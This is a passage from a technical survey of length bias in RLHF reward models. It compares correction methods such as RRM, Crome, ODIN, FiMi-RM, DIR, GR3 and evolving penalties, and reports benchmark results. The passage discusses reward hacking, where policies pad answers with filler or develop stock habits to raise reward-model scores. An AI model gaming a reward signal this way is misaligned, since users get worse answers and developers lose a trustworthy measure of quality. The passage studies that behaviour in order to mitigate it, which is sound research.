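The 14-point rise in Chat Hard accounts for nearly all of the net gain. The Reasoning score fell by 4 points, which raised its error rate by almost three quarters, from 5.4% to 9.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that math and coding answers depend less on features such as length and format, and that developers could check those answers directly instead of using a reward model.

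The loss in Reasoning may not be typical. When Srivastava and colleagues trained their own versions of RRM on a different dataset, Reasoning improved for two larger base models but fell from 79.3% to 73.4% in a Bradley–Terry model with 2 billion parameters.

Unlike padding, RRM can be used without knowing in advance which feature is the problem. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added the same prefix to some of a policy's samples and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked samples with the prefix less often than the ordinary reward model. The prefix was an easier problem than length, though, because it has nothing to do with how good an answer is.

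RRM also never isolates the effect of length. When the egg answer is preferred to the page about taxes, the reward model learns that relevance matters more than length, but it can still reward length. The ties come closer to isolating length, since two off-topic answers are equally useless and may differ a lot in length. But a reward model could fit the ties by ignoring length only in off-topic answers and continuing to reward it elsewhere. Kim and colleagues similarly object that RRM does not change length while holding content fixed.

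### Combining ties with quality edits

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, places pairs of answers under unrelated questions and labels them as ties. It also adds pairs made by rewriting answers. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality or relevance, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities. Crome labels the better version in each pair as preferred.

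These edits could easily make length bias worse, since clearer or more complete answers are often longer. To counter this, Crome pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The length gap stays the same, but the improvement is irrelevant to the new question. If the reward model still scores the longer answer higher, the tie loss reduces the difference in scores. Crome does the same with the original pairs.

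With separate scores for each response, as in a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, the RewardBench averages were:

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome's lead over RRM came mostly from Safety, where it scored 6 to 11 points higher. On Chat Hard, two of the three Crome models did slightly worse than RRM. The Safety gain probably comes more from the quality edits than from any change in length preference, but RewardBench averages can't separate the two effects.

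The edits do not seem to require an especially strong model. When Srivastava and colleagues used Gemma-3-27B, an open model, instead of Gemini to make them, a reward model that compares the two responses directly still reached 85.2%, compared with 82.5% for RRM.

### Making length count only when the prompt asks for it

Length sometimes matters because the user has set a limit. Cai and colleagues use such limits to train a reward model to recognize length, hoping that it will then stop scoring responses higher just for being longer.

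The first and most obvious design put a length limit before the prompt of an ordinary preference pair. In one version, the response that obeyed the limit was labeled the winner, even if people had preferred the other one. The reward models quickly learned to check the limit, but they usually judged content no better than models trained without limits, and often worse. Keeping the original labels did not solve the problem. The limit gave the models an easy rule to follow, and their accuracy on content rose at first during training and then fell.

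Cai and colleagues' method, response-conditioned modeling, keeps the response the same and changes the prompt. Suppose the 35-word egg answer from earlier is the chosen response in its pair. The method adds a copy of the prompt with an instruction to use at most 20 words. The answer exceeds that limit, so it should score lower with the instruction than without it. If the egg answer is the rejected response, the added instruction might allow 50 words. The answer meets that limit, so it should score higher with the instruction than without it.

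Let $x_1$ be the prompt with a limit that the chosen response $y_w$ breaks, and $x_2$ the prompt with a limit that the rejected response $y_l$ meets. The loss for the added pairs is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x_1,y_w)\big)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second kind of pair. Since both sides contain the same response, the reward model cannot find the winner by comparing lengths. It has to compare the response with the instruction. The ordinary preference pairs stay in the training data.

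Both kinds of added pair are necessary. A reward model trained with only the broken-limit pairs can learn that any length instruction lowers the score. This is roughly what happened, as instructions lowered the score even when the response obeyed them. Models trained with only one kind of added pair judged content about as well as ordinary reward models, or worse, and did worse than chance at recognizing which response obeyed a limit.

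To measure whether a reward model judges content, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite their test pairs so that each appears twice, once with the preferred response shorter and once with it longer. A model that only measures length would score 50%. For comparison, they included ODIN, a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length.

| Base model | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
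|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

The gains of 11 to 17 points are large, but the test has a flaw because GPT-4o lengthened rejected responses using a prompt to "add relevant details or elaborations," which may have improved some of them. The labels still look mostly right. Twenty volunteers, told to ignore length and format, judged ten pairs each and agreed with 90.5% of the labels.

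In a more direct test of length bias, Cai and colleagues rewrote each preferred response at three lengths while trying to keep its meaning. The ordinary reward model's scores rose with length, ODIN's went up and down, and the response-conditioned model's stayed nearly flat.

It is not obvious why this works, because the added pairs contain no direct evidence that length has no value when the prompt doesn't mention it. Cai and colleagues argue that a model that represents length explicitly no longer confuses it with quality. That is plausible, but they have tested the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. In a later conference presentation, they also reported better results than with random pairing, the augmentation that Singhal and colleagues had tried.

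### How these methods compare with padded pairs

| Method | New text | Natural data lost | Risk of editing errors | Treatment of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length matching | None | Often most pairs | None | Equal in both responses, so its effect stays unknown |
| Length balancing | None | At least 11% to 26% in the three datasets above; none with reweighting | None | Balanced |
| Length term in pair selection | The policy's own samples | No prompts, but some candidates go unused | None | Balanced on average |
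| RRM | None | None | None | Balanced |
| Crome | Answers rewritten by a language model | None | Yes | Balanced by ties |
| Response-conditioned modeling | One instruction per added pair | None | Very low | Fixed, while the instruction changes |
| Padded pairs | Answers rewritten by a language model | None if the developer keeps the natural pairs | Yes | Isolated if the content stayed the same |

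Methods that leave responses unedited can still take a lot of computation. RRM trains on more than three times as many examples as the original dataset contains, and it has to train a first reward model for the filter. Cai and colleagues say their additions roughly double the number of pairs. Two additions per original pair would triple the number, so they may add only one for some pairs. By comparison, Kim and colleagues needed about 945,000 rewrites.

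The methods also fail in different ways. A bad rewrite can give a padded pair the wrong label, as when GPT-4o-mini adds a useful fact. RRM's labels are rarely wrong in this way, because a response drawn at random from 700,000 pairs seldom suits the new prompt, though it can if, for instance, both users asked for a poem. Balancing doesn't change any labels, but the choice of pairs can still create a penalty for length.

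It is an open question how well padded pairs would do against RRM or response-conditioned modeling on the same data. Kim and colleagues compared their reward models with ODIN but not with either of these methods. They group both with methods that use randomized or loosely controlled response pairs. That description fits RRM fairly well, but it is hard to see how it applies to response-conditioned modeling, where both sides of a pair have the same response.

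A developer who already has a large preference dataset could reasonably start with RRM or response-conditioned modeling, because neither depends on a rewriter keeping the meaning fixed. If the resulting reward model still scored padded answers higher, a small number of padded pairs could target the remaining bias. Testing for that bias also requires some rewriting, as it did for Cai and colleagues, but a few hundred rewrites are enough, and people can read them all.

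## Length penalties and learned length corrections

Developers can also leave the preference data alone and correct the reward model's score, or the objective that trains it. The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\ell(y)$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the response's length in tokens and $\alpha$ is the penalty per token. The method needs no rewriting or retraining, so it works even with a reward model that the developer can't change. The main difficulty is choosing $\alpha$.

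### One price for every token

Under a length penalty, a policy gains from adding a sentence only if the sentence raises the reward model's score by more than $\alpha$ per token. For example, the 40-token answer about boiling an egg could be extended with 16 tokens of filler: "Here is what you need to know. It is important to follow these steps." A 150-token answer about replacing a light switch could be extended with a safety step of the same length: "Switch off the power at the breaker first, and check that it is off."

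Suppose the reward model adds 0.40 points for the filler, purely because it makes the answer longer. For the safety step, the model adds 0.20 points for content but only 0.10 for length, because the second answer is already long.

| | Filler in the egg answer | Safety step in the switch answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens added | 16 | 16 |
| Points for length | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Points for content | 0 | 0.20 |
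| Change in score without a penalty | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| Change in score with $\alpha = 0.03$ | −0.08 | −0.18 |

In this example, whose numbers are invented, a coefficient of 0.03 points per token removes the filler, but it also trains the policy to leave out the step that protects the user from an electric shock. A smaller coefficient doesn't help, because the policy drops the safety step above 0.019 and the filler only above 0.025. If the reward model gave 0.40 points for length in both answers, any coefficient between 0.025 and 0.0375 would remove the filler and keep the safety step. But real reward models don't seem to reward length equally everywhere, as the fitted curves below show.

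The right coefficient also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* tests a penalty of 0.001 points per token during PPO. This would subtract 0.016 points for the egg filler, far too little to deter it here, but a full point for a 1,000-token explanation. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training with this penalty lowered the average over nine benchmarks from 62.8% to 61.4%, and accuracy on the grade-school math test GSM8K fell from 83.9% to 76.0%. With a second starting model, however, the average rose slightly, from 55.7% to 56.5%.

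### Subtracting a fitted curve

Instead of one price per token, a developer can estimate how much a particular reward model pays for each length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats the observed score as a sum of the score the response deserves and a bias that depends on its length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell(y)), \qquad \hat r^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat b(\ell(y))$$

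The method estimates the bias at a given length by fitting a regression line to the scores of responses of similar length. It requires scored responses but no preference labels, and it doesn't change the reward model. In the example above, a correct curve would subtract 0.40 points for the egg filler and 0.10 for the longer switch answer. The filler would then add nothing to the score, and the safety step would still add 0.20.

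The accuracy of the estimated length curve depends on which responses are used to fit it. Suppose a reward model assigns a score of 1 to both a 50-token and a 60-token answer to one question, and a score of 3 to both a 200-token and a 210-token answer to another. It shows no preference for length within either question. A line fitted to all four responses still rises by about 0.013 points per token, because the second question has both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting that line from the scores puts the longer answer to each question about 0.13 points below the shorter one.

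Fein and colleagues applied the calibration to five reward models, using 64 responses to each of 512 prompts. Across all responses pooled, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation after calibration was negative for four of the five models. Best-of-N sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, so the same-prompt correlation is the relevant measure there.

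### Training the score to ignore length

ODIN, the 2024 method that Cai and colleagues used for comparison, builds the correction into training. Two small output layers, or heads, take the same internal representation of a response as input. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. Their sum has to predict the preference labels, and two further terms divide the work between them:

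$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta r_Q + \Delta r_L)\big] + \lambda_1\big(|\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell)\big) + \lambda_2\,\big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

$\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation within a batch, and $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the weights of the quality and length heads. The middle term pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward zero and the length score's correlation toward one. The last term discourages the heads from using the same features. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only $r_Q$.

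A Pearson correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. If a score rises with length up to 100 tokens and then falls, the correlation can be zero even though length still matters. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore fit a curve first. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model, length bias included. A small neural network then learns to predict that model's score from the response's length alone. In a 2025 preprint, Zhao and colleagues give the network's input as 32 sines and cosines of the length,

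$$\sin\!\big(\ell/10000^{2j/32}\big),\quad \cos\!\big(\ell/10000^{2j/32}\big), \qquad j = 0,\dots,15,$$

which makes it easy for the network to represent bends in the curve.

In the last stage, the two models take turns training, switching every eight steps. With $\hat r$ as the small network's prediction, their losses are

$$L_{\text{fit}} = -|\rho(r,\hat r)|, \qquad L_{\text{debias}} = L_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r,\hat r)|$$

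where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss. The small network keeps looking for any pattern that links length to the score, and the reward model keeps removing it. Before this correction, the fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly. The same 16 tokens of filler would therefore earn more in a short answer than in a long one.

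Zhao and colleagues judge the result by accuracy on two kinds of test pair, those in which people preferred the longer response and those in which they preferred the shorter one:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, longer preferred | Qwen2.5-7B, shorter preferred | Gemma2-9B, longer preferred | Gemma2-9B, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
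| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM comes closest to equal accuracy, but equal accuracy is not necessarily the right target. In the earlier example, where the longer response was usually better and annotators ignored length, a reward model that always preferred the better response would agree with the annotators on 87.5% of the pairs won by the longer response and 56.3% of those won by the shorter one. This is a gap of 31 points, even though the model has no length bias. A gap of 3 points, as with Gemma2-9B, could therefore mean that the method removed the bias or that it overcorrected. The rise in length-controlled win rates, both in best-of-8 sampling and after DPO, is better evidence for FiMi-RM.

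### Limiting what the score reveals

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* replaces correlation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another and is zero only when the two are unrelated. The method, DIR, aims to maximize

$$I(\text{preference};\, x, y, \bar y) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b)$$

where $\bar y$ is the other response in the pair and $b$ records whether the chosen response is the longer one. Maximizing the first term amounts to ordinary Bradley–Terry training. For the second, a small classifier $q$ tries to guess $b$ from $H$, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. Training then reduces an upper bound on what those representations reveal about $b$. For a batch of $B$ pairs it is

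$$\frac1B\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid H_i) - \frac1B\sum_{j}\log q(b_j\mid H_i)\Big]$$

(The printed loss has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake.) Suppose the longer response won half the pairs in a batch. A pair then contributes about 1.10 to this sum if the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and nothing if the classifier can only guess, with probability 0.5.

DIR works for any feature that a developer can label. The same paper also uses it against flattering openings and against bold text and lists. For length, though, the label records only which response is longer, so a 10-token difference counts the same as a 1,000-token one.

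On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.533 to 0.468. That was the lowest among the methods compared, but most of the correlation remained, perhaps because longer answers in RM-Bench really are better. After PPO, the policy averaged 66.2% on the nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for a policy trained with a popular open reward model. Most of that gain came from three benchmarks, one each for reading comprehension, trivia and following instructions. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the change in length preference.

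### Putting length back where people want it

The methods so far apply the same standard to every prompt. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* argues that people want longer answers to some questions than to others. It contrasts a request for a simple explanation of something with a question about what makes garlic spicy. Its method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), trains a quality head and a length head much as ODIN does, but it keeps the length head and adds a third head that sets a weight from the prompt alone:

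$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

On WebGPT, the ordinary reward model was 62.2% accurate, ODIN 57.9% and ALBM 63.2%. Both corrected models' scores had almost no correlation with length, so ALBM seems to avoid ODIN's loss of accuracy without restoring the overall correlation. Another test in the paper used edited responses from four topic areas, including baking and legal advice, to measure how much a reward model's accuracy depended on which response was longer. ALBM's reliance on length followed the human preference in each area more closely than ODIN's did.

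ALBM still learns the weight $w(x)$ from ordinary preference labels. If people prefer longer legal answers because those answers mention more exceptions, the labels look the same as if people liked the length itself. ALBM would then raise $w(x)$ for legal questions, and a policy could earn the length reward by adding filler.

### Why a token count cannot separate filler from substance

The egg filler and the safety step are both 16 tokens long, so a correction that depends only on length would adjust the reward by the same amount whichever one was added to a given answer. This does no harm if the correction subtracts exactly the excess reward the model gives for length, but ordinary responses aren't enough to determine that amount.

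Suppose a reward model's score is $r = q + b\ell$, where $q$ is what it gives for content and $b$ is what it pays for each token regardless of content. Longer responses usually contain more, so $q$ also rises with length, on average by $c$ points per token. A line through the scores then has a slope of $b + c$. Subtracting it leaves

$$r - (b+c)\,\ell = q - c\,\ell$$

A sentence of average usefulness now adds nothing to the score, and one that is useful but less dense than average, such as a routine safety warning, lowers it. The regression can't separate $b$ from $c$, for the same reason that preference labels couldn't separate length from quality.

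Pushing the correlation between reward and length to zero during training has the same effect. In the earlier example, a reward model that scores only quality puts the longer response ahead by 1.10 points in 70% of pairs and behind by 1.10 in the rest. The longer response leads by 0.44 points on average, so the scores correlate with length even though the model has no length bias. To remove the correlation, the model would have to subtract 0.44 points from the longer response, which is about the same penalty that length balancing produced. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer more detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that the right correlation may not be zero.

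A padded pair separates the two because length changes while $q$ stays the same. Dividing the rise in score by the number of added tokens gives $b$ with no contribution from $c$.

### Removing a direction for verbosity

Fein and colleagues base a correction on rewritten answers without retraining the reward model. They take the GSM8K solutions described earlier, each in a concise and a verbose version, and record the reward model's final internal representation $h$ of each. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$ that points from concise toward verbose. They call this a linear probe, and they remove it from every later representation:

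$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

If the score is a weighted sum of the representation, $r = w^{\top}h$, the corrected score is $r - (p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p)$. The amount subtracted depends on how verbose the response appears in the reward model's representation, so two responses with the same token count can get different corrections.

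To test for length bias, they measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one:

| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before and after | Verbose correct solution, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
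| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |

The four newer models lost between 7 and 25 points when the correct solution was the verbose one, and AllenAI-Llama-8B fell almost to chance. Longer solutions have more places for a small mistake, which may explain part of the drop. But the probe recovered most of the drop for three of the four models, so much of it probably came from a penalty on verbosity. A developer who assumed that every reward model favors length and subtracted a length penalty would have made these four worse.

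The old DeBERTa model shows the opposite bias. Its 83.7% score on verbose solutions came almost entirely from length, and without the verbose direction it could no longer distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The probe had little effect on general accuracy, with the five models' average on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the verbose solutions also contain more explanation, so the direction $p$ mixes wordiness with thoroughness, and removing it could also remove some credit for a well-explained answer. Pairs padded with only filler would give a direction that better isolates wordiness.

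For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues instead built the probe from the two longest and two shortest of 64 natural responses to each prompt. This again mixes length with content, since the longest responses probably say more. The average absolute correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt still fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On GSM8K, they built a new probe from model-written solutions and used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, with nearly all of the gain coming from DeBERTa. Accuracy with the newer models changed by no more than 0.2 points.

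### Scoring one step at a time

A process reward model scores each step of a math solution instead of the whole answer. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) padded individual steps by duplicating text or having a language model rewrite them more wordily. They found that the longer versions scored higher although the reasoning was the same.

Their correction combines a length penalty with a second model, the bias estimator. If $r$ is the original score of a step and $s$ is the estimator's output, between 0 and 1, the corrected score is

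$$r^* = r\,s - c\,s - \alpha\,\ell = (r-c)\,s - \alpha\,\ell$$

The estimator gets the step blurred with random noise, so that it picks up style and length more easily than mathematical content. Joint training makes its output $s$ correlate strongly with length and $r$ correlate weakly with length, and requires the product $r\,s$ to predict whether the step is correct.

In the second form of the formula, a larger $s$ raises the corrected score of any step with $r$ above $c$. Training rewards a strong correlation between the estimator's output and length in either direction, so the $s$ terms may not count against long steps, although the explicit penalty $\alpha\ell$ always does.

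Zheng and colleagues tested the method by picking the best of 16 solutions, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step. With solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2% on MATH500 and from 71.0% to 73.8% on GSM-Plus, and the chosen solutions were much shorter. With two weaker math models, MATH500 accuracy rose by only 0.2 and 1.0 points. A plain length penalty barely changed accuracy. Locally weighted regression, a curve-fitting method used in post-hoc calibration, lowered it to 39.0% on MATH500 with the Llama solutions.

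Math is a favorable case for length correction because every training step has a correctness label, which developers can use to detect when the correction has cut too much. They have no such label for essays or advice.

### Rules applied while the policy trains

Recent methods change how training uses the reward model's scores without changing the reward model itself. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

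Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue against subtracting a penalty in this setting, because a policy can then earn reward by being brief even when its answers are bad. In their experiments, every coefficient they tried led the policy to shorten its responses quickly while the task reward got worse. Their method, GR3, multiplies instead:

$$\hat R = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

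where $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group. A response with no reward gains nothing from being short. Comparing each response with its own group also lets a hard question have longer answers than an easy one.

Multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with length works only if rewards are never negative. If the reward is −2, a smaller factor moves it closer to zero, so a longer response gets a higher reward. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer has to convert them first, for instance to a scale from 0 to 1.

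Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found another problem. When responses have similar rewards, a length factor can reverse which ones the policy learns from. Take four responses with an average length of 200 tokens and set $\alpha = 0.5$:

| Response | Reward | Tokens | Reward minus average | GR3 reward | GR3 reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
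| A | 0.70 | 300 | +0.08 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.66 | 150 | +0.04 | 0.48 | +0.06 |
| C | 0.60 | 100 | −0.02 | 0.48 | +0.06 |
| D | 0.52 | 250 | −0.10 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

The best response, A, now has a negative advantage, and the below-average response C has a positive one. As a safeguard, GR3 sets $\alpha$ so that a top-scoring response of average length keeps a positive advantage. A would have scored 0.47 at 200 tokens and stayed above the group's average, but the safeguard doesn't cover it at 300 tokens. When Weng and colleagues applied GR3 to stored groups of responses, 11.7% of the advantages changed sign, compared with only 0.3% when they first converted the same rewards to pass or fail.

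Their own rule, QGLAS, calculates advantages from quality alone and adds a length bonus afterwards:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i$$

The factor $h_i$ is above zero only if the response already has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average length of the responses with positive advantages. In the example, only B gets a bonus, and A, C and D keep their original advantages. The strength $\lambda_g$ is larger when the favored responses have similar rewards, so brevity works as a tie-breaker. When responses were about 30% shorter than under quality-only training, QGLAS kept 98% to 102% of the quality gain, while GR3 and a similar method from Nvidia kept 68% to 76%.

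But if the reward model wrongly scores a padded response above the group's average, QGLAS still makes that response more likely, because it relies on the reward model's scores to measure quality. Weng and colleagues mainly used Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalized verbosity in the GSM8K test. QGLAS might do worse with a reward model that favors length.

### Penalties written in words

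Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe unwanted behavior in words instead of counting tokens. Every five training steps, a language model examines 32 of the policy's responses along with their scores. It looks for habits that the reward model seems to encourage and may write a penalty for one of them. A second language model then checks every response against the current list, and the reward becomes

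$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. The method drops a penalty once the policy no longer triggers it.

In one of their examples, a counseling task, about 60% of replies came to begin with "Okay" when training used the reward model alone, and many replies asked several questions at once. Their examples are not mainly about padding, but a similar penalty for restating the conclusion or opening with a stock phrase would work well against filler. In the example at the start of this section, it would lower the reward for the egg filler but not for the safety step, although both have 16 tokens.

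This method works only if the judge recognizes filler, and the judge has to check every response, which makes training more expensive. The method can also correct a habit only once it is common enough to appear in a small sample, whereas padded pairs can correct the reward model before the policy starts training.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones. In each added pair, the preferred response had none of the listed habits and the other had at least one. Accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy, its score on an outside counseling benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the habits it developed were new. The added pairs differed in more than the listed habits, so this was not a test of padding. But a reward model with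 a smaller length bias could fail in the same way.

### What each method needs to know in advance

| Method | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Length penalty | A price per token that suits the reward model's scale |
| Post-hoc calibration | Scored responses from prompts like those the policy will get |
| ODIN and FiMi-RM | Preference pairs, and the assumption that a good score is unrelated to length |
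| ALBM | Preference pairs from enough kinds of prompt to show where people want longer answers |
| DIR | A label for the unwanted feature, such as which response is longer |
| CoLD | Correctness labels for individual steps |
| Linear probe | Concise and verbose versions of the same answers |
| GR3 | Rewards that are never negative, and several responses to each prompt |
| QGLAS | A reward model whose judgment of quality is already sound |
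| Penalties in words | Language models that can find and recognize the unwanted habits |
| Padded pairs | Rewrites that add length and nothing else |

A developer could also use padded pairs to set a length penalty. Scoring a few hundred pairs at several starting lengths would show how much empty text raises the reward model's score at each length. In the opening example, 16 tokens of padding would add 0.40 points to the short answer and 0.10 to the long one. Subtracting those amounts would leave no gain for the egg filler and a gain of 0.20 points for the content of the safety step.

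## How much response length falls when a policy is trained

Five studies compare policies trained with an ordinary reward and with one corrected for length bias. In all five, the corrected reward led to shorter responses, by about 2% to more than 50%. With padded pairs, responses were 45% shorter, but that result comes from a single study with an unusual starting policy.

### Growth and fall

A correction can make responses shorter than they would otherwise have been and still leave them longer than before training. It therefore takes two measures to describe the change in average length $\ell$:

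$$\text{growth} = \frac{\ell_{\text{after training}}}{\ell_{\text{before training}}} - 1, \qquad \text{fall} = 1 - \frac{\ell_{\text{corrected reward}}}{\ell_{\text{ordinary reward}}}$$

Suppose a policy averages 100 tokens per response before training, 200 after training with the ordinary reward, and 150 after training with the corrected one. Responses are 25% shorter with the corrected reward than with the ordinary one, but still 50% longer than before training.

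In the table, the results for padded pairs come from Kim and colleagues, those for RRM and ODIN from Liu and colleagues, those for FiMi-RM from Zhao and colleagues, those for DIR from *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, and those for GR3 from Li and colleagues. GR3 keeps the ordinary reward model and rescales its scores during training. The last column gives length-controlled (LC) win rates unless otherwise noted.

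| Method | Starting model | Training | Unit | Length before | Ordinary reward | Corrected reward | Fall | Quality, ordinary to corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded and length-fixed pairs | OpenLLaMA-3B, fine-tuned | PPO | Probably characters | 2,061 | 2,048 | 1,118 | 45% | 18.97% to 37.18% |
| RRM | Gemma-2-9B-it | DPO | Characters | Not reported | 2,416 | 1,723 | 29% | 33.46% to 52.49% |
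| ODIN | Gemma-2-9B-it | DPO | Characters | Not reported | 2,416 | 1,559 | 35% | 33.46% to 48.29% |
| RRM | Gemma-2-9B-it | Best-of-64 | Characters | Not reported | 2,992 | 1,770 | 41% | 40.52% to 62.82% |
| FiMi-RM | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | DPO | Tokens | Not reported | 254 | 174 | 31% | 58.56% to 62.17% |
| FiMi-RM | Gemma2-9B, fine-tuned | DPO | Tokens | Not reported | 267 | 189 | 29% | 57.35% to 59.47% |
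| DIR | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | Tokens | Not reported | 701 | 685 | 2% | Plain win rate, 44.1% to 49.1% |
| DIR | OpenRLHF-Llama-3-8B-SFT | DPO | Tokens | Not reported | 437 | 405 | 7% | Plain win rate, 38.6% to 45.3% |
| GR3 | Qwen3-8B | GRPO | Tokens | 1,171 | 2,343 | 1,178 | 50% | Arena-Hard score, 90.6 to 92.8 |
| GR3 | Qwen3-4B | GRPO | Tokens | 1,139 | 2,374 | 1,377 | 42% | Arena-Hard score, 85.8 to 85.9 |

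The change in response length during training can be calculated only for padded pairs and GR3. Ordinary training doubled the response length of GR3's starting models, and the correction prevented most or all of that increase. In the padded-pair experiment, ordinary training left length unchanged, and training with the corrected reward cut it to about half its starting value.

### What a length-controlled win rate measures

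AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares a policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent. The judge tends to prefer longer responses, so a policy can raise its win rate by writing more. To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues proposed the length-controlled win rate in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). They fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

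$$P(\text{policy wins on } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's general advantage over the opponent, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between their responses, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

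Suppose a policy's responses are always one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, with $\theta = -0.5$ and $\phi = 0.8$. If we ignore the difficulty term, the policy's ordinary win rate would be $\sigma(-0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.76) \approx 53\%$. Removing the length term lowers it to $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 38\%$.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two policies. In Liu and colleagues' DPO runs, the ODIN policy had a lower plain win rate than the policy trained with the ordinary reward model (37.13% against 41.07%), but its length-controlled win rate was almost 15 points higher.

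But like post-hoc calibration, this regression can't separate length from useful information, so $\phi$ includes some of the credit for that information, which is lost when the length term is removed. The measure also gives no credit for saving the reader time, since two equally good policies get the same win rate even if one writes twice as much. And it doesn't correct for any preference the judge has for lists, bold text or flattery.

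Liu and colleagues call their method equivalent to this measure because both keep the part of a preference that length does not explain. Plain win rates are therefore worth checking too, because if a training method and its test both treat useful detail as length, the test won't show that the method removed too much.

### Padded pairs cut length below the starting point

Kim and colleagues began all their own PPO runs from the same policy, an OpenLLaMA-3B model fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They trained it with the existing reward model and with the two that they had fully fine-tuned on edited comparisons. The results below are averages over three runs:

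| Policy | Average length | Plain win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2,061 | 25.71% | 16.97% |
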